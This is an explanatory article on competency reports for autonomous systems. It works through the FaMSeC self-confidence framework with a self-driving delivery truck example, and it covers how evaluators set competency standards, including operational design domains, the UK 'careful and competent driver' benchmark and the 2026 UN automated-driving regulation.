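# Competency reporting for autonomous systems

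## What a competency report is

A competency report is a statement of how well an autonomous system is likely to do a task under given conditions, measured against a standard that an evaluator has set. The system may be a delivery robot, an uncrewed aircraft or software alone. The reader is usually a supervisor, the person who must decide whether to give the system the task. Most supervisors did not build the system and cannot inspect its workings.

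People who supervise other people seldom need a competency report, because they can watch someone do one job well and guess, usually rightly, what else that person can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2023 that this skill fails completely for AI programs, because a program can do one task well and still have a far narrower range of competence than any human who performs it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same observation and adds that autonomous systems generally cannot work out their own limits or communicate them, as people expect a colleague to do.

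There is fair evidence that people carry the habit over to machines anyway. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied trust in a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. Trust in one task spread to others regularly enough for a model to predict it for new tasks and users. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), people's estimates of a robot's capability moved by 0.14 on average between the first task and the second, and by 0.17 between the first and the third. The difference is small but statistically significant, so people distinguish between tasks to some degree. They seem to distinguish less well between abilities. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

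*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gathered 18,972 judgements of language models. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. Where mistakes had serious consequences, the more capable models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction left people overconfident. The models in the study, including GPT-4, are long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular model. Suppose one program can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second can do everything the first can and more. But a user who sees its strong answers may well conclude that it can do all mathematics, give it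 single-variable problems too, and end up with more errors than a user of the first program.

Familiarity with AI may help. An exploratory analysis in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that whether a tool's errors fell on easy or hard tasks mattered mostly to participants who rarely follow AI-related content. But a supervisor who knows AI well in general may still know little about how well a particular agent does a particular job. A competency report is meant to provide that information.

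### The delivery truck

Israelsen and colleagues develop their definitions using a simple example. A self-driving truck has to deliver doughnuts across a road network. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the load if it intercepts the truck. Ground sensors give some indication of where the gang is. A dispatcher, who does not know the software in detail and cannot steer the truck, decides before departure whether to send it. The task is difficult because the quickest route may lead straight into the gang, and a detour to find out where the gang is takes time.

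| Term | Meaning | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The algorithms, models and data that make the decisions | The route-planning software, as distinct from the truck |
| Context | The hardware limits, starting state and surroundings in which the agent works | This road network, these sensors, the onboard processor, the weather |
| Outcome | Any result of interest | Time to delivery, interceptions by the gang, damaged doughnuts |
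| Evaluator | Whoever judges the agent's competency | The dispatcher, the bakery's owner, an engineer, a city official, or the software itself |
| Competency standard | The benchmark, or set of benchmarks, for outcomes or behaviour | An acceptable rate of successful deliveries |
| Competency indicator | A number or label for how far the agent exceeds or falls short of the standard in that context | A score for the margin between predicted and acceptable delivery times |
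| Competency report | The statement, built from one or more indicators, that goes to the supervisor | What the dispatcher reads before releasing the truck |

An agent acts in a context and produces outcomes. The evaluator compares those outcomes with a standard, and the size of the margin determines the indicator. A change in the agent, the context or the standard can therefore change the indicator. Two identical trucks running identical software should get different reports if one truck's processor is overheating. Israelsen and colleagues point out that an agent able to deliver doughnuts can probably deliver medical supplies over the same roads, since the cargo does not make the driving harder. But a hospital might reasonably require a higher success rate than a bakery, and the same agent would then fall short.

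Reports also differ in how tightly they specify the context. A loose report might state that the truck can cross city streets safely with heavy loads in hot weather. A tight one would state that it can avoid the gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts at no more than 50 km/h, provided the sensors stay between 0 and 30 °C. The tight version covers fewer cases, but a dispatcher can check tonight's run against it. Evaluators can make this comparison before a run, during it if, for example, a road closes, or afterwards to decide whether the software needs an upgrade. The dispatcher needs the comparison before the run, which is the case most of the worked methods address.

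### How the agent plans

To compute an indicator before the truck leaves, the evaluator needs a prediction of what the agent will do. Israelsen and colleagues get this prediction from the agent's own planning model, a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task as a series of steps using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

In the delivery task, a state consists of the positions of the truck and the gang. The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for a given state and action, such as the chance that the gang reaches a certain junction just as the truck does. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the truck and the gang got there. The simple version assumes that the sensors always reveal the gang's position. If they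 don't, the agent has to plan with probabilities over where the gang might be, which requires a harder class of model.

The rewards encode what the user prefers. Israelsen and colleagues picked illustrative values: +1000 when the truck reaches the goal, −1000 when the gang catches it, and −100 for every other time step. A truck that spends six steps on the road and then arrives scores 400. One caught after three steps scores −1300. A truck that wanders for twelve steps before arriving safely scores −200. The total combines speed and safety, so a dispatcher who cares only about safe arrival cannot judge it from the total alone.

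A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state: at this junction, with the gang two blocks north, turn right. The algorithm that works out a policy from the model is a solver. It looks for the policy with the highest value in each state *s*, where value means the expected sum of discounted future rewards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Value iteration, a well-known solver, is guaranteed to find the best policy, but it has to work through every combination of state and action, which takes too long for large problems. Navigating robots therefore commonly use approximate solvers. Monte Carlo tree search, the solver in the delivery example, explores only states that the agent can reach from its current state, and its policy improves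 the longer it runs.

Once there is a policy, software can simulate the delivery under it, and each simulated run is called a rollout. Because the gang moves at random in the model, two rollouts of the same policy can end differently. Running many rollouts gives a spread of results, showing how often the truck arrives, how late it is, and how often the gang catches it. The evaluator can then compare the whole spread with the standard.

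### Assumptions that fail

A rollout is only as good as the model behind it, which was built by people with limited time. No real agent has unlimited computing power or complete information, and neither do its designers, a limitation called bounded rationality. Every agent therefore rests on assumptions about what matters. The truck's designers thought about the gang's typical behaviour, but they may not have considered how unusual weather affects the sensors, or that a manager might later insist on minimum fuel consumption. Some assumption will eventually fail in use, and competence often drops sharply when it does.

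An obvious response is to write the assumptions down and monitor them. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao et al., 2023) takes roughly this approach so that a robot can predict when it can and cannot carry out a task. Israelsen and colleagues consider this a strong starting point but doubt that it scales, because a sophisticated agent relies on a huge number of assumptions, checking them all could take more computing than the original decisions, and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. A broken assumption also doesn't settle the result, since the gang's motorcycles might break down too. Israelsen and colleagues prefer to look at how far the predicted or observed results of all the assumptions together fall from the standard.

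This takes fewer resources, but it does not solve the original problem. If the model omits the weather, no number of rollouts from it will reveal a problem with the weather. Israelsen and colleagues concede that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. Partly for that reason, their scheme covers more than predicted results.

### What the agent achieves, and how

The scheme is Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). Machine self-confidence is an agent's computed assessment of its own ability to do a task, given the limits of its knowledge and reasoning. It differs from a probability of success. For example, a truck may be very likely to arrive just inside its time limit, but an engineer would not put much confidence in a design with so thin a margin.

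"Factorized" means that the assessment comes in parts. Israelsen and colleagues assess what an agent achieves separately from how it achieves it, and one of their simulations shows why. On one road network, they ran the truck with a policy that the solver had not had time to finish. Every rollout ended with a negative total reward, which the outcome indicator correctly predicted with a value of −1, the bottom of its scale. But a dispatcher who saw only that number might conclude that the roads were too dangerous and cancel the run, when the problem was the planning, which more computing time could have fixed.

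FaMSeC has five indicators:

- Outcome assessment: how the range of predicted results compares with the results the evaluator wants.
- Solver quality: how good the policy is, given the approximations that went into it.
- Model validity: how closely the agent's model and data match the real world.
- Alignment with user intent: how faithfully the agent's version of the task, rewards included, reflects what the user meant.
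- Past performance: what earlier experience, including that of other agents on similar tasks, implies for this one.

Outcome assessment covers the "what" and the other four indicators mostly cover the "how". A good outcome score can be trusted only if solver quality is also good, but the solver score does not depend on the outcome score in the same way. Israelsen and colleagues give full computations for outcome assessment and solver quality, while for the remaining three they mostly describe the obstacles and some possible approaches. They do not regard the list as complete, and some indicators are unnecessary in easy cases. For example, if the solver can find the exact best policy for a small problem, there is no point in scoring its approximations.

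### Explanations and proofs

Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make the decisions of algorithms understandable to people. According to Israelsen and colleagues, *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) treats competency reporting as a special problem within that field because a report helps to justify trust. In practice, though, a competency report differs considerably from an explanation of a single decision. From such an explanation, a dispatcher learns why the truck turned left at the bridge. Explanation methods of this kind usually assume that the truck can do the job, which is what the dispatcher has to decide. FaMSeC leaves individual turns unexplained and instead assesses whether the process that produces them is good enough for tonight's delivery. The two approaches can inform each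 other. Some explanation methods identify the states in which a wrong action would have the worst consequences, and it makes sense to look for the limits of competence there. But such an analysis inherits any error in the rewards and misses any critical state that the policy does not cover.

Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than any number of rollouts. An engineer writes the task and the agent's decision rules in a precise logic, and software checks whether the agent must satisfy the requirements. In a deterministic setting, the answer is a guaranteed yes or no. Some tools also construct a plan that is correct from the outset. However, ordinary users and even designers find it hard to translate "get there safely and don't be late" into logic, and the computation grows quickly when much of the task is uncertain, as it is with a gang moving at random. Engineers then often settle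 for conservative simplifications and guarantees that hold with a certain probability. Israelsen and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary and acknowledge that FaMSeC currently lacks formal guarantees. A proof also depends on assumptions, since it holds for the system as the engineer described it.

### From hand-coded confidence to computed reports

The term "machine self-confidence" goes back to Hutchins and colleagues in 2015. In their system, designers used their own expertise to code the indicator values by hand, and a display showed users where the machine's perception or decision-making might fall short. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) notes the drawback that experts had to assign a value in advance for every scenario the machine could encounter. A truck on a new road network would have no indicator values. Matthew Aitken's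 2016 master's thesis at the University of Colorado Boulder, and a workshop paper he wrote with Ahmed and others that year, began the work that became FaMSeC. In FaMSeC, the agent calculates the values from information it already has from setting up and solving the task.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took up the problem for machine learning in January 2019, when it announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. The programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, posed the supervisor's question: "Under what conditions do you let the machine do its job?" DARPA's announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90 per cent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99 per cent accurate but has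 done it fewer than 100 times.

The example is less evenly balanced than it looks. If the accuracy figures came from those same runs, 99 correct out of 100 would still put the second car's true rate above about 94 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of runs matters more as a sign of how many different situations the car has met, since a hundred wet nights include fewer unusual ones than a thousand. Readers would miss this difference if a report gave the car's accuracy but not its experience.

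The solicitation, DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, argued that learning systems and their surroundings had become too complex for end users to rely on traditional verification and validation. It divided the work into four areas. Researchers were first to give learning systems a memory of the conditions they had encountered, then find ways to summarise learned behaviour as readable strategies (its example was a car's rule to drive slowly on dirt roads). They were then to combine the two into "competency statements" that people could understand, and finally demonstrate the results on military platforms. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* reported that SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems won contracts totalling about $21 million. The programme has since ended. DARPA also helped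 fund the FaMSeC research.

The 2024 survey by Conlon and colleagues sorted work on self-assessment, which was scattered across robotics, artificial intelligence and human factors, into three families. Test-based methods use statistical measures to compare what an agent does, or is likely to do, with what it should do. Learning-based methods train a model of the agent's competence from experience. In work by Basich and colleagues, for instance, an agent learns from human feedback how much autonomy suits the conditions, though only for a single task and mainly to improve its own performance. Knowledge-based methods use facts that experts have encoded, such as the conditions that must hold before and after each step of a task. They can support a dialogue with the user, but someone has to write the knowledge base, and it rarely carries over to tasks with many kinds of uncertainty.

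FaMSeC is mainly test-based, but it also has elements of the other two, since it uses learned models to judge solvers and relies on people to supply the standards. Ahmed is an author of both the survey of the field and FaMSeC, the field's most detailed scheme. The journal version of Israelsen and colleagues' paper, dated August 2025, brings the group's work together. Earlier that year, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, applied outcome assessment to an uncrewed aircraft on a surveillance mission with several targets. They found that the indicator reflected changes in the aircraft's ability to meet the mission's requirements.

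## How an evaluator sets a competency standard

A competency indicator measures distance from a standard, so someone has to set the standard before the agent can compute the indicator. People usually start from a phrase such as "safe and on time". To make that measurable, they have to choose an outcome, a minimum level, the conditions, the period and the required probability, and decide who has the authority to make those choices.

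### A complete standard for the truck

| Choice | For the doughnut delivery |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The truck reaches the customer with its load |
| Minimum level | At most ten time steps on the road, and no interception by the gang |
| Conditions | This road network, up to 200 kg of doughnuts, no more than 50 km/h, sensors between 0 and 30 °C |
| Period | All runs that start within one quarter |
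| Required probability | 95 per cent of those runs |
| Who decides | The bakery's owner, within the city's traffic rules |

The standard is that, under these conditions, the truck must arrive within ten steps, uncaught, in at least 95 per cent of the runs it starts in a quarter. The figures are invented, but a dispatcher could check every part of the standard. It counts all runs started because a run in which the truck turned back halfway might otherwise be left out.

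The bakery's standard combines a level, ten steps, which separates good runs from bad ones, and a frequency, 95 per cent, which is the share of runs that must be good. An evaluator can tighten either one alone, and the choice can reverse which of two planners looks better. Suppose a cautious planner arrives within ten steps in 97 per cent of runs, but within seven in only 40 per cent. A bold planner arrives within seven steps in 85 per cent of runs, and the gang catches it in the rest. Only the cautious planner meets the bakery's standard. If the owner had asked for seven steps in 80 per cent of runs, only the bold planner would pass.

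The level can also be expressed as a total reward. Under the illustrative rewards that Israelsen and colleagues chose, the agent loses 1000 points for ten steps on the road and earns 1000 for arriving, while capture always leaves the total at −1000 or below. Without discounting, a run meets the level exactly when its total reward is zero or more. If an engineer later changed the rewards, zero would no longer correspond to ten steps, and someone would have to recalculate the threshold.

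The period affects how strict the frequency is. If runs succeed or fail independently, a truck that succeeds in 95 per cent of them has only a 36 per cent chance of completing twenty in a row. An owner who wants a 90 per cent chance of twenty clean runs needs a truck that succeeds in about 99.5 per cent of them. But runs may not be independent. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warned in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report for the US Department of Defense, that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time, so twenty identical trucks sent out on one bad night might all lose their loads.

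An evaluator can easily set a high required success rate, but confirming it takes many tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is above 95 per cent, an evaluator needs 59 runs without a failure. For 99.9 per cent, the evaluator needs about 3,000. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of weapons containing energetic materials, which armed forces field only after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below about one in a million. No feasible number of tests could establish that, so the evaluator has to build an argument from all the available evidence. An evaluator can run thousands of rollouts, but they show only how often the truck succeeds in the model.

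An evaluator also has to decide which runs to count. A truck that achieves 95 per cent over three months of quiet, dry evenings has shown less competence than one that achieves it over three months of storms. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that statistical sampling can solve this problem, because nobody is likely to know how often an autonomous system will meet each combination of conditions.

### Who chooses, and what they know

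According to Israelsen and colleagues, a standard may come from an individual user, a company policy, a design specification, or a professional or legal body. For the same truck, the bakery's owner might set a rate of successful deliveries, while a city official might care more about police tickets and complaints from residents. Neither standard is wrong, but a truck could meet the owner's by speeding past a school. A standard that omits something important won't reveal that an agent does it badly, and tuning the agent to that standard may make it do worse.

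An evaluator using FaMSeC needs to understand the task but not the planning algorithm. A dispatcher new to the city may not understand the task well enough to know whether ten steps is a good time or a poor one. Setting the level just below the results of the truck's own rollouts would guarantee that the truck passes. Records from human drivers on the same roads would be a better guide. Without such records, the dispatcher can often still say which of two results is worse, even if they cannot put a number on either, and some forms of standard need only that comparison.

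### The forms a standard can take

The simplest standard is a threshold on one quantity, such as ten steps or a total reward of zero. Each run passes or fails, so the results are easy to count. But a truck that arrives one step late counts the same as one robbed by a gang. An evaluator who is unsure which threshold to use can try several and see how the indicator changes.

Sorting outcomes into ordered classes keeps late deliveries distinct from robberies. The dispatcher might rank runs as on time, late, turned back or robbed, then require at least 95 per cent to be on time and no more than 1 per cent to end in robbery. This doesn't require deciding how many late deliveries are as bad as one robbery, whereas the reward numbers in the planning model set that ratio even if nobody chose it deliberately.

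A standard can also be a whole distribution. Israelsen and colleagues note that the expected time for a task could be a single mean or a spread of times. The choice can greatly change the evaluator's verdict. For example, a truck that always takes eight steps has the same mean as one that takes five steps on four runs out of five and twenty on the fifth. A customer who opens at a fixed hour will notice the difference, and comparing the full distributions would reveal it. However, the evaluator needs a distribution to compare with, which usually requires a long record of earlier deliveries.

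If there is no agreed number, the evaluator can name a reference system and require the agent to match it. The reference might be a human driver, last year's software or, for the quality of the planning alone, a solver that the evaluator trusts. The evaluator then doesn't have to choose a level, but someone has to measure the reference, and the agent can meet the standard while having the same weaknesses as the reference.

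A standard may instead be a list of assumptions that must hold, as in the assumption tracking of Cao and colleagues. For example, the list may require that the sensors work, the map is current and the processor is below a certain temperature. An evaluator can check these assumptions before there is any outcome. The weakness of such a list is that it describes when the truck ought to succeed but includes no measure of success. In practice, evaluators tend to combine the forms, as the bakery's standard does with a threshold on time, a rule against capture and a list of conditions.

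### Broad and bounded statements

The meaning of a competency report depends heavily on the conditions it covers. Israelsen and colleagues describe a broad statement, such as that the truck is safe on city streets in hot weather, as "marginalizing" over some variables, which in probability means averaging across them.

An average can hide large differences between conditions. If a truck succeeds in 99 per cent of runs on dry roads and 75 per cent on wet ones, and one run in six is wet, its overall rate is 95 per cent. That rate is accurate, but it would badly mislead a dispatcher on a wet night. A supervisor can use it to infer how the truck will do over many runs, provided that the mix of conditions stays roughly the same. This may be the information a city wants when deciding whether to admit a fleet.

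From the bounded statement, with its limits on range, load, speed and sensor temperature, the dispatcher can infer what the truck can do tonight, as long as tonight's conditions fall inside every limit. The dispatcher can't tell from it whether a load of 210 kg is safe. The statement also implies that the truck can cope with all the limits together, but an evaluator who varied load, speed and temperature one at a time has not shown this. It gives no frequency either, so a dispatcher who reads that the truck "can" avoid the gang still doesn't know whether it does so in 90 per cent of runs or 99.9.

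### Operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles have a standard way to state the conditions in which a system is designed to work. They call this set of conditions the operational design domain. ISO 34503, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), provides the common vocabulary for describing it. The standard applies mainly to level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a person ready to take over, and level 4 vehicles, which need nobody to take over within their conditions. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so its domain has no limits.

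ISO 34503 sorts conditions under three headings:

- Scenery elements are things that stay in one place, including roads, lanes, junctions, signs and bridges.
- Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each heading branches into finer attributes. In the draft standard, ISO (2022) required anyone who names a general attribute to accept everything beneath it, so a developer who lists only "rainfall" has included downpours. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, the developer has to say so, and the draft's example sets the limit at 2.5 mm an hour. Attributes can also depend on each other. In another of the draft's examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain.

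The published standard also distinguishes the design domain from two others. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where someone wants to use the vehicle, and the current operational domain is the conditions around it now. For the delivery truck, the design domain might extend only to light rain, while the target domain is a city with occasional storms and the current domain is tonight's drizzle. A gap between the design and target domains shows where the truck is not fit for the city, or where someone must reduce the risk in another way. ISO notes that a city council could write a domain definition into a purchasing specification, and a manufacturer could write one to describe what its vehicle can and cannot do. Comparing the two documents is a large part of judging competency before deployment.

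Under the ISO draft, the vehicle must keep comparing current conditions with its design domain during a trip, and it should have time to react before it crosses the boundary. It can pull over or otherwise make itself safe, alert a person to take over, or continue in a reduced mode. In trials, a dispatcher may do the checking. The draft also called for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the vehicle should not engage.

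No domain definition will list everything that a vehicle might meet, as ISO acknowledges, so it matters how the definition treats unlisted conditions. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, describes two modes from OpenODD, a related industry format. A restrictive definition places unlisted conditions outside the domain, while a permissive one places them inside. If nobody thought about dust storms, the truck stays in during one under a restrictive definition and goes out under a permissive one. For a supervisor, the restrictive mode is safer, though it prevents some deliveries that would have gone well.

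Natural language leaves room for other mistakes. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) expresses an ISO 34503 domain as a restrictive definition in a configuration language that software can check. Its template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. It has no default for the side of the road traffic drives on, so whoever writes the definition has to choose one. The software check catches missing or out-of-range values, but it can't determine whether 2.7 metres was the right limit.

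Simplifying the vocabulary also has risks. Because ISO 34503 is so detailed, *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) proposed a shorter scheme that regulators and the mass media could use to compare vehicles. The scheme is based on country, road users, road types and environmental conditions. It concentrates on weather that affects visibility or grip, and leaves out wind and temperature. That is reasonable for a public comparison of cars, but it would omit one of the most important conditions for the doughnut truck, whose sensors are reliable only between 0 and 30 °C.

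Neither scheme would cover the gang. Its members are road users, but no standard attribute covers the chance that a road user will steal the cargo. The ISO draft allows authors to add attributes if they supply an objective measurement for each, so someone would have to decide how to measure the presence of a gang. Vehicle faults are also hard to fit in, because a design domain mainly describes surroundings, though ISO 34503 has an annex on adding the vehicle's internal condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports that Rødseth and colleagues proposed a wider "operational envelope" for ships, which also covers the abilities of the human operators and the fallbacks available.

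Even a thorough design domain tells the evaluator only which conditions the developers had in mind. It doesn't specify how well the vehicle must perform in those conditions, or how often it must perform that well.

### The careful and competent driver

British law sets the standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive by using human drivers as the reference system. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles, which should aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that their use makes the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The phrase "careful and competent" was already in use, and the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes it as the legal benchmark for judging whether a human driver is driving safely.

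The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, recounts the long disagreement that led to this standard. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had considered three candidates: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. In 2022 the commissions recommended that the transport secretary publish a standard, which left the choice of level to a politician. When the government of the day proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

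Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could reach this one. In a further round of evidence in 2025, several respondents said that "careful and competent" was not a high standard even for people. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that a higher standard would not match the emerging international rules. Part of the dispute is about delay. If automated vehicles would prevent deaths, a stricter standard that keeps them off the road for longer would let some of those deaths happen, but nobody can calculate how many without knowing how safe the vehicles are.

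The draft statement of June 2026 sets the level at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, the minimum that the Act allows. It makes the phrase testable by describing how a vehicle must behave. Ten principles require, among other things, that a vehicle obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, behave predictably and deal safely with other road users. Another principle keeps the vehicle within the limits it was designed for, which brings the operational design domain into the standard. Behaviour was chosen partly because an examiner can observe it before authorisation. It also matched how members of the public described good driving in six workshops commissioned by the department, although participants often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

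Work by British and Dutch agencies shows how the assessment might go further. Britain's driving-test agency, working with its vehicle-approval agency, has adapted the framework its examiners use for learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more exact definition for lane-keeping systems, which would define a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the country's training programme for driving examiners. This would replace a vague description with a group of real people whose driving an assessor could observe.

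One respondent to the 2025 call for evidence and one workshop participant suggested a number instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport declined, partly because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Collision rates also differ between types of road, official figures miss some collisions, and data problems in some police forces make local comparisons unreliable. A vehicle must also be authorised before it can build up a collision record, so the figures come too late for the authorisation decision.

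These are good reasons not to make a collision rate the entry test. But the department's approach assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. The draft doesn't establish this. A vehicle could drive without a mistake throughout an examination and still have a rare fault that kills someone once in ten million miles. The principles also set no limit on how often a vehicle may react late to hazards. The annual review of fleet performance that the Act requires may eventually provide that limit.

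The human benchmark is uncertain as well. The department argues that careful and competent drivers are safer than average, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. This is very likely true, but nobody knows how much safer they are, because collision statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest. As evidence that automated vehicles can do well, the department cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, which found an 85 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The department takes this to be better than an average human driver would do, but cautions that it concerns one operator, outside the UK. A final principle in the draft is that any comparison should use data from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This is the right comparison, but it would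 be very hard to make at present.

Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, an article in a transport newsletter, rejects the benchmark, pointing out that human driving produced more than 40,000 deaths in 2023. It proposes instead that automated vehicles should be about ten times safer than human drivers overall, and no worse than human drivers in any single operational design domain. The second condition stops a company from offsetting dangerous performance in fog or in one neighbourhood with good results elsewhere. It is a sensible safeguard for any standard that relies on an average, although it multiplies the data required. The British draft has a weaker version, under which vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users.

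The ten principles are still a proposal. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reported that the final statement would go before Parliament for approval in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation. Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a letter to a parliamentary committee gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulatory framework.

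### The UN regulation

The same benchmark appears in international rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, in two parallel texts. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement, which includes the United States and lets each country decide how much to adopt.

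After the vote, the United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of the draft UN Regulation on 30 July 2026. The regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of those countries object.

The UN Regulation, as quoted in the British consultation, requires, "as a general concept", safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". It differs from the British draft mainly in how a manufacturer shows that it meets this standard. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service and its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm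 Sidley's analysis of the draft global technical regulation, found requirements such as not causing a collision, but no quantitative performance thresholds. Manufacturers must describe the operational design domain, including geography, roads, weather, lighting and other traffic.

This changes who sets the measurable part of the standard. Regulators set the general level, the manufacturer proposes what would count as reaching it, and an approval authority decides whether to accept the argument. The arrangement suits a technology that no fixed test could cover, and it resembles the evidence-based argument that Sparrow and colleagues recommended for military systems. It also gives the most influence over the criterion to the manufacturer, which knows the vehicle best but wants approval. The British government intends to apply both the UN rules, at type approval, and its own principles, at authorisation.

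Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supported much of the draft global regulation but objected to this gap. It argued that a hypothetical human driver is a reasonable starting point but is insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and regulators can check. The problem is worse in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment a safety case could become an unreviewed statement by the company. It also asked that crash reports show whether the vehicle was outside its design domain, and that companies disclose the miles driven with the system engaged. Regulators need that mileage to calculate a crash rate they can compare with human drivers'.

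## Comparing predicted outcomes with the standard

Once there is a standard, an evaluator can compare the agent's likely results with it. In FaMSeC, this comparison produces the outcome assessment indicator, a score between −1 and 1 that Israelsen and colleagues compute before the task starts. For the truck, the standard requires arrival within ten time steps without capture, which under the illustrative rewards means a total reward of at least zero. The evaluator, or software acting for the evaluator, then works through six steps:

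1. Fix the policy, the road network and the starting positions, and simulate the delivery many times.
2. Record the outcome of interest, *z*, for each rollout. Here *z* is the total reward without discounting.
3. Collect the results in a histogram, which approximates the probability of each outcome.
4. Set the threshold *z\**, the lowest acceptable outcome. Here *z\** is 0.
5. Average the amounts by which runs exceed *z\**, and separately the amounts by which they fall short, each time dividing by the total number of runs.
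6. Convert the ratio of the two averages into a score.

Suppose that 70 of 100 rollouts arrive after six steps, for 400 points each. Another 20 arrive after twelve steps, for −200 each, and in the last 10 the gang catches the truck after three steps, for −1300 each. The average excess over all rollouts is 0.7 × 400, or 280, and the average shortfall is 0.2 × 200 + 0.1 × 1300, or 170. The ratio of excess to shortfall is 280 / 170, about 1.65, and the score is (280 − 170) / (280 + 170), about 0.24. The score would be 1 if no rollout fell short of the threshold, −1 if none exceeded it, and 0 if the average excess and shortfall were equal.

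Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 rollouts of the best possible policy on one typical road network. The histogram of outcomes had two peaks, one for arrivals and one for captures. Captures were slightly more common, so the score was negative. Because no policy could do better in that model, the low score reflected the roads and starting positions, not bad planning. They then compared three networks, with 1,000 rollouts on each. On the first, the truck could not reach the goal without capture, and the score indicated no chance of success. The second had a few open routes, and its score was higher but still low. The third had several escape routes, and its score was much higher.

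### Why the agent's expected reward is not enough

The expected reward that the agent's planner maximises is already a prediction of how well the agent will do. Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons why an evaluator shouldn't just require this value to exceed some minimum in every state. One practical reason is that somebody would have to choose an acceptable value for every state, including states the truck will never visit.

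A more serious problem is that an expected reward is an average, so it hides the spread of results. In the example above, the average total reward is 110, while a truck that always arrived safely after nine steps would average 100. The first truck looks slightly better, although it misses the standard in 30 per cent of runs and the second never does. The average also combines good and bad results, so quick arrivals offset robberies.

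Finally, reward values have no fixed scale. If an engineer doubled every reward, the truck would drive as before but its expected reward would double. Engineers also adjust rewards repeatedly until the agent behaves as they want, so the final values may only loosely reflect what anyone cares about. Conlon and colleagues add that a user who sets a threshold in reward points has to understand the reward function, which few supervisors will.

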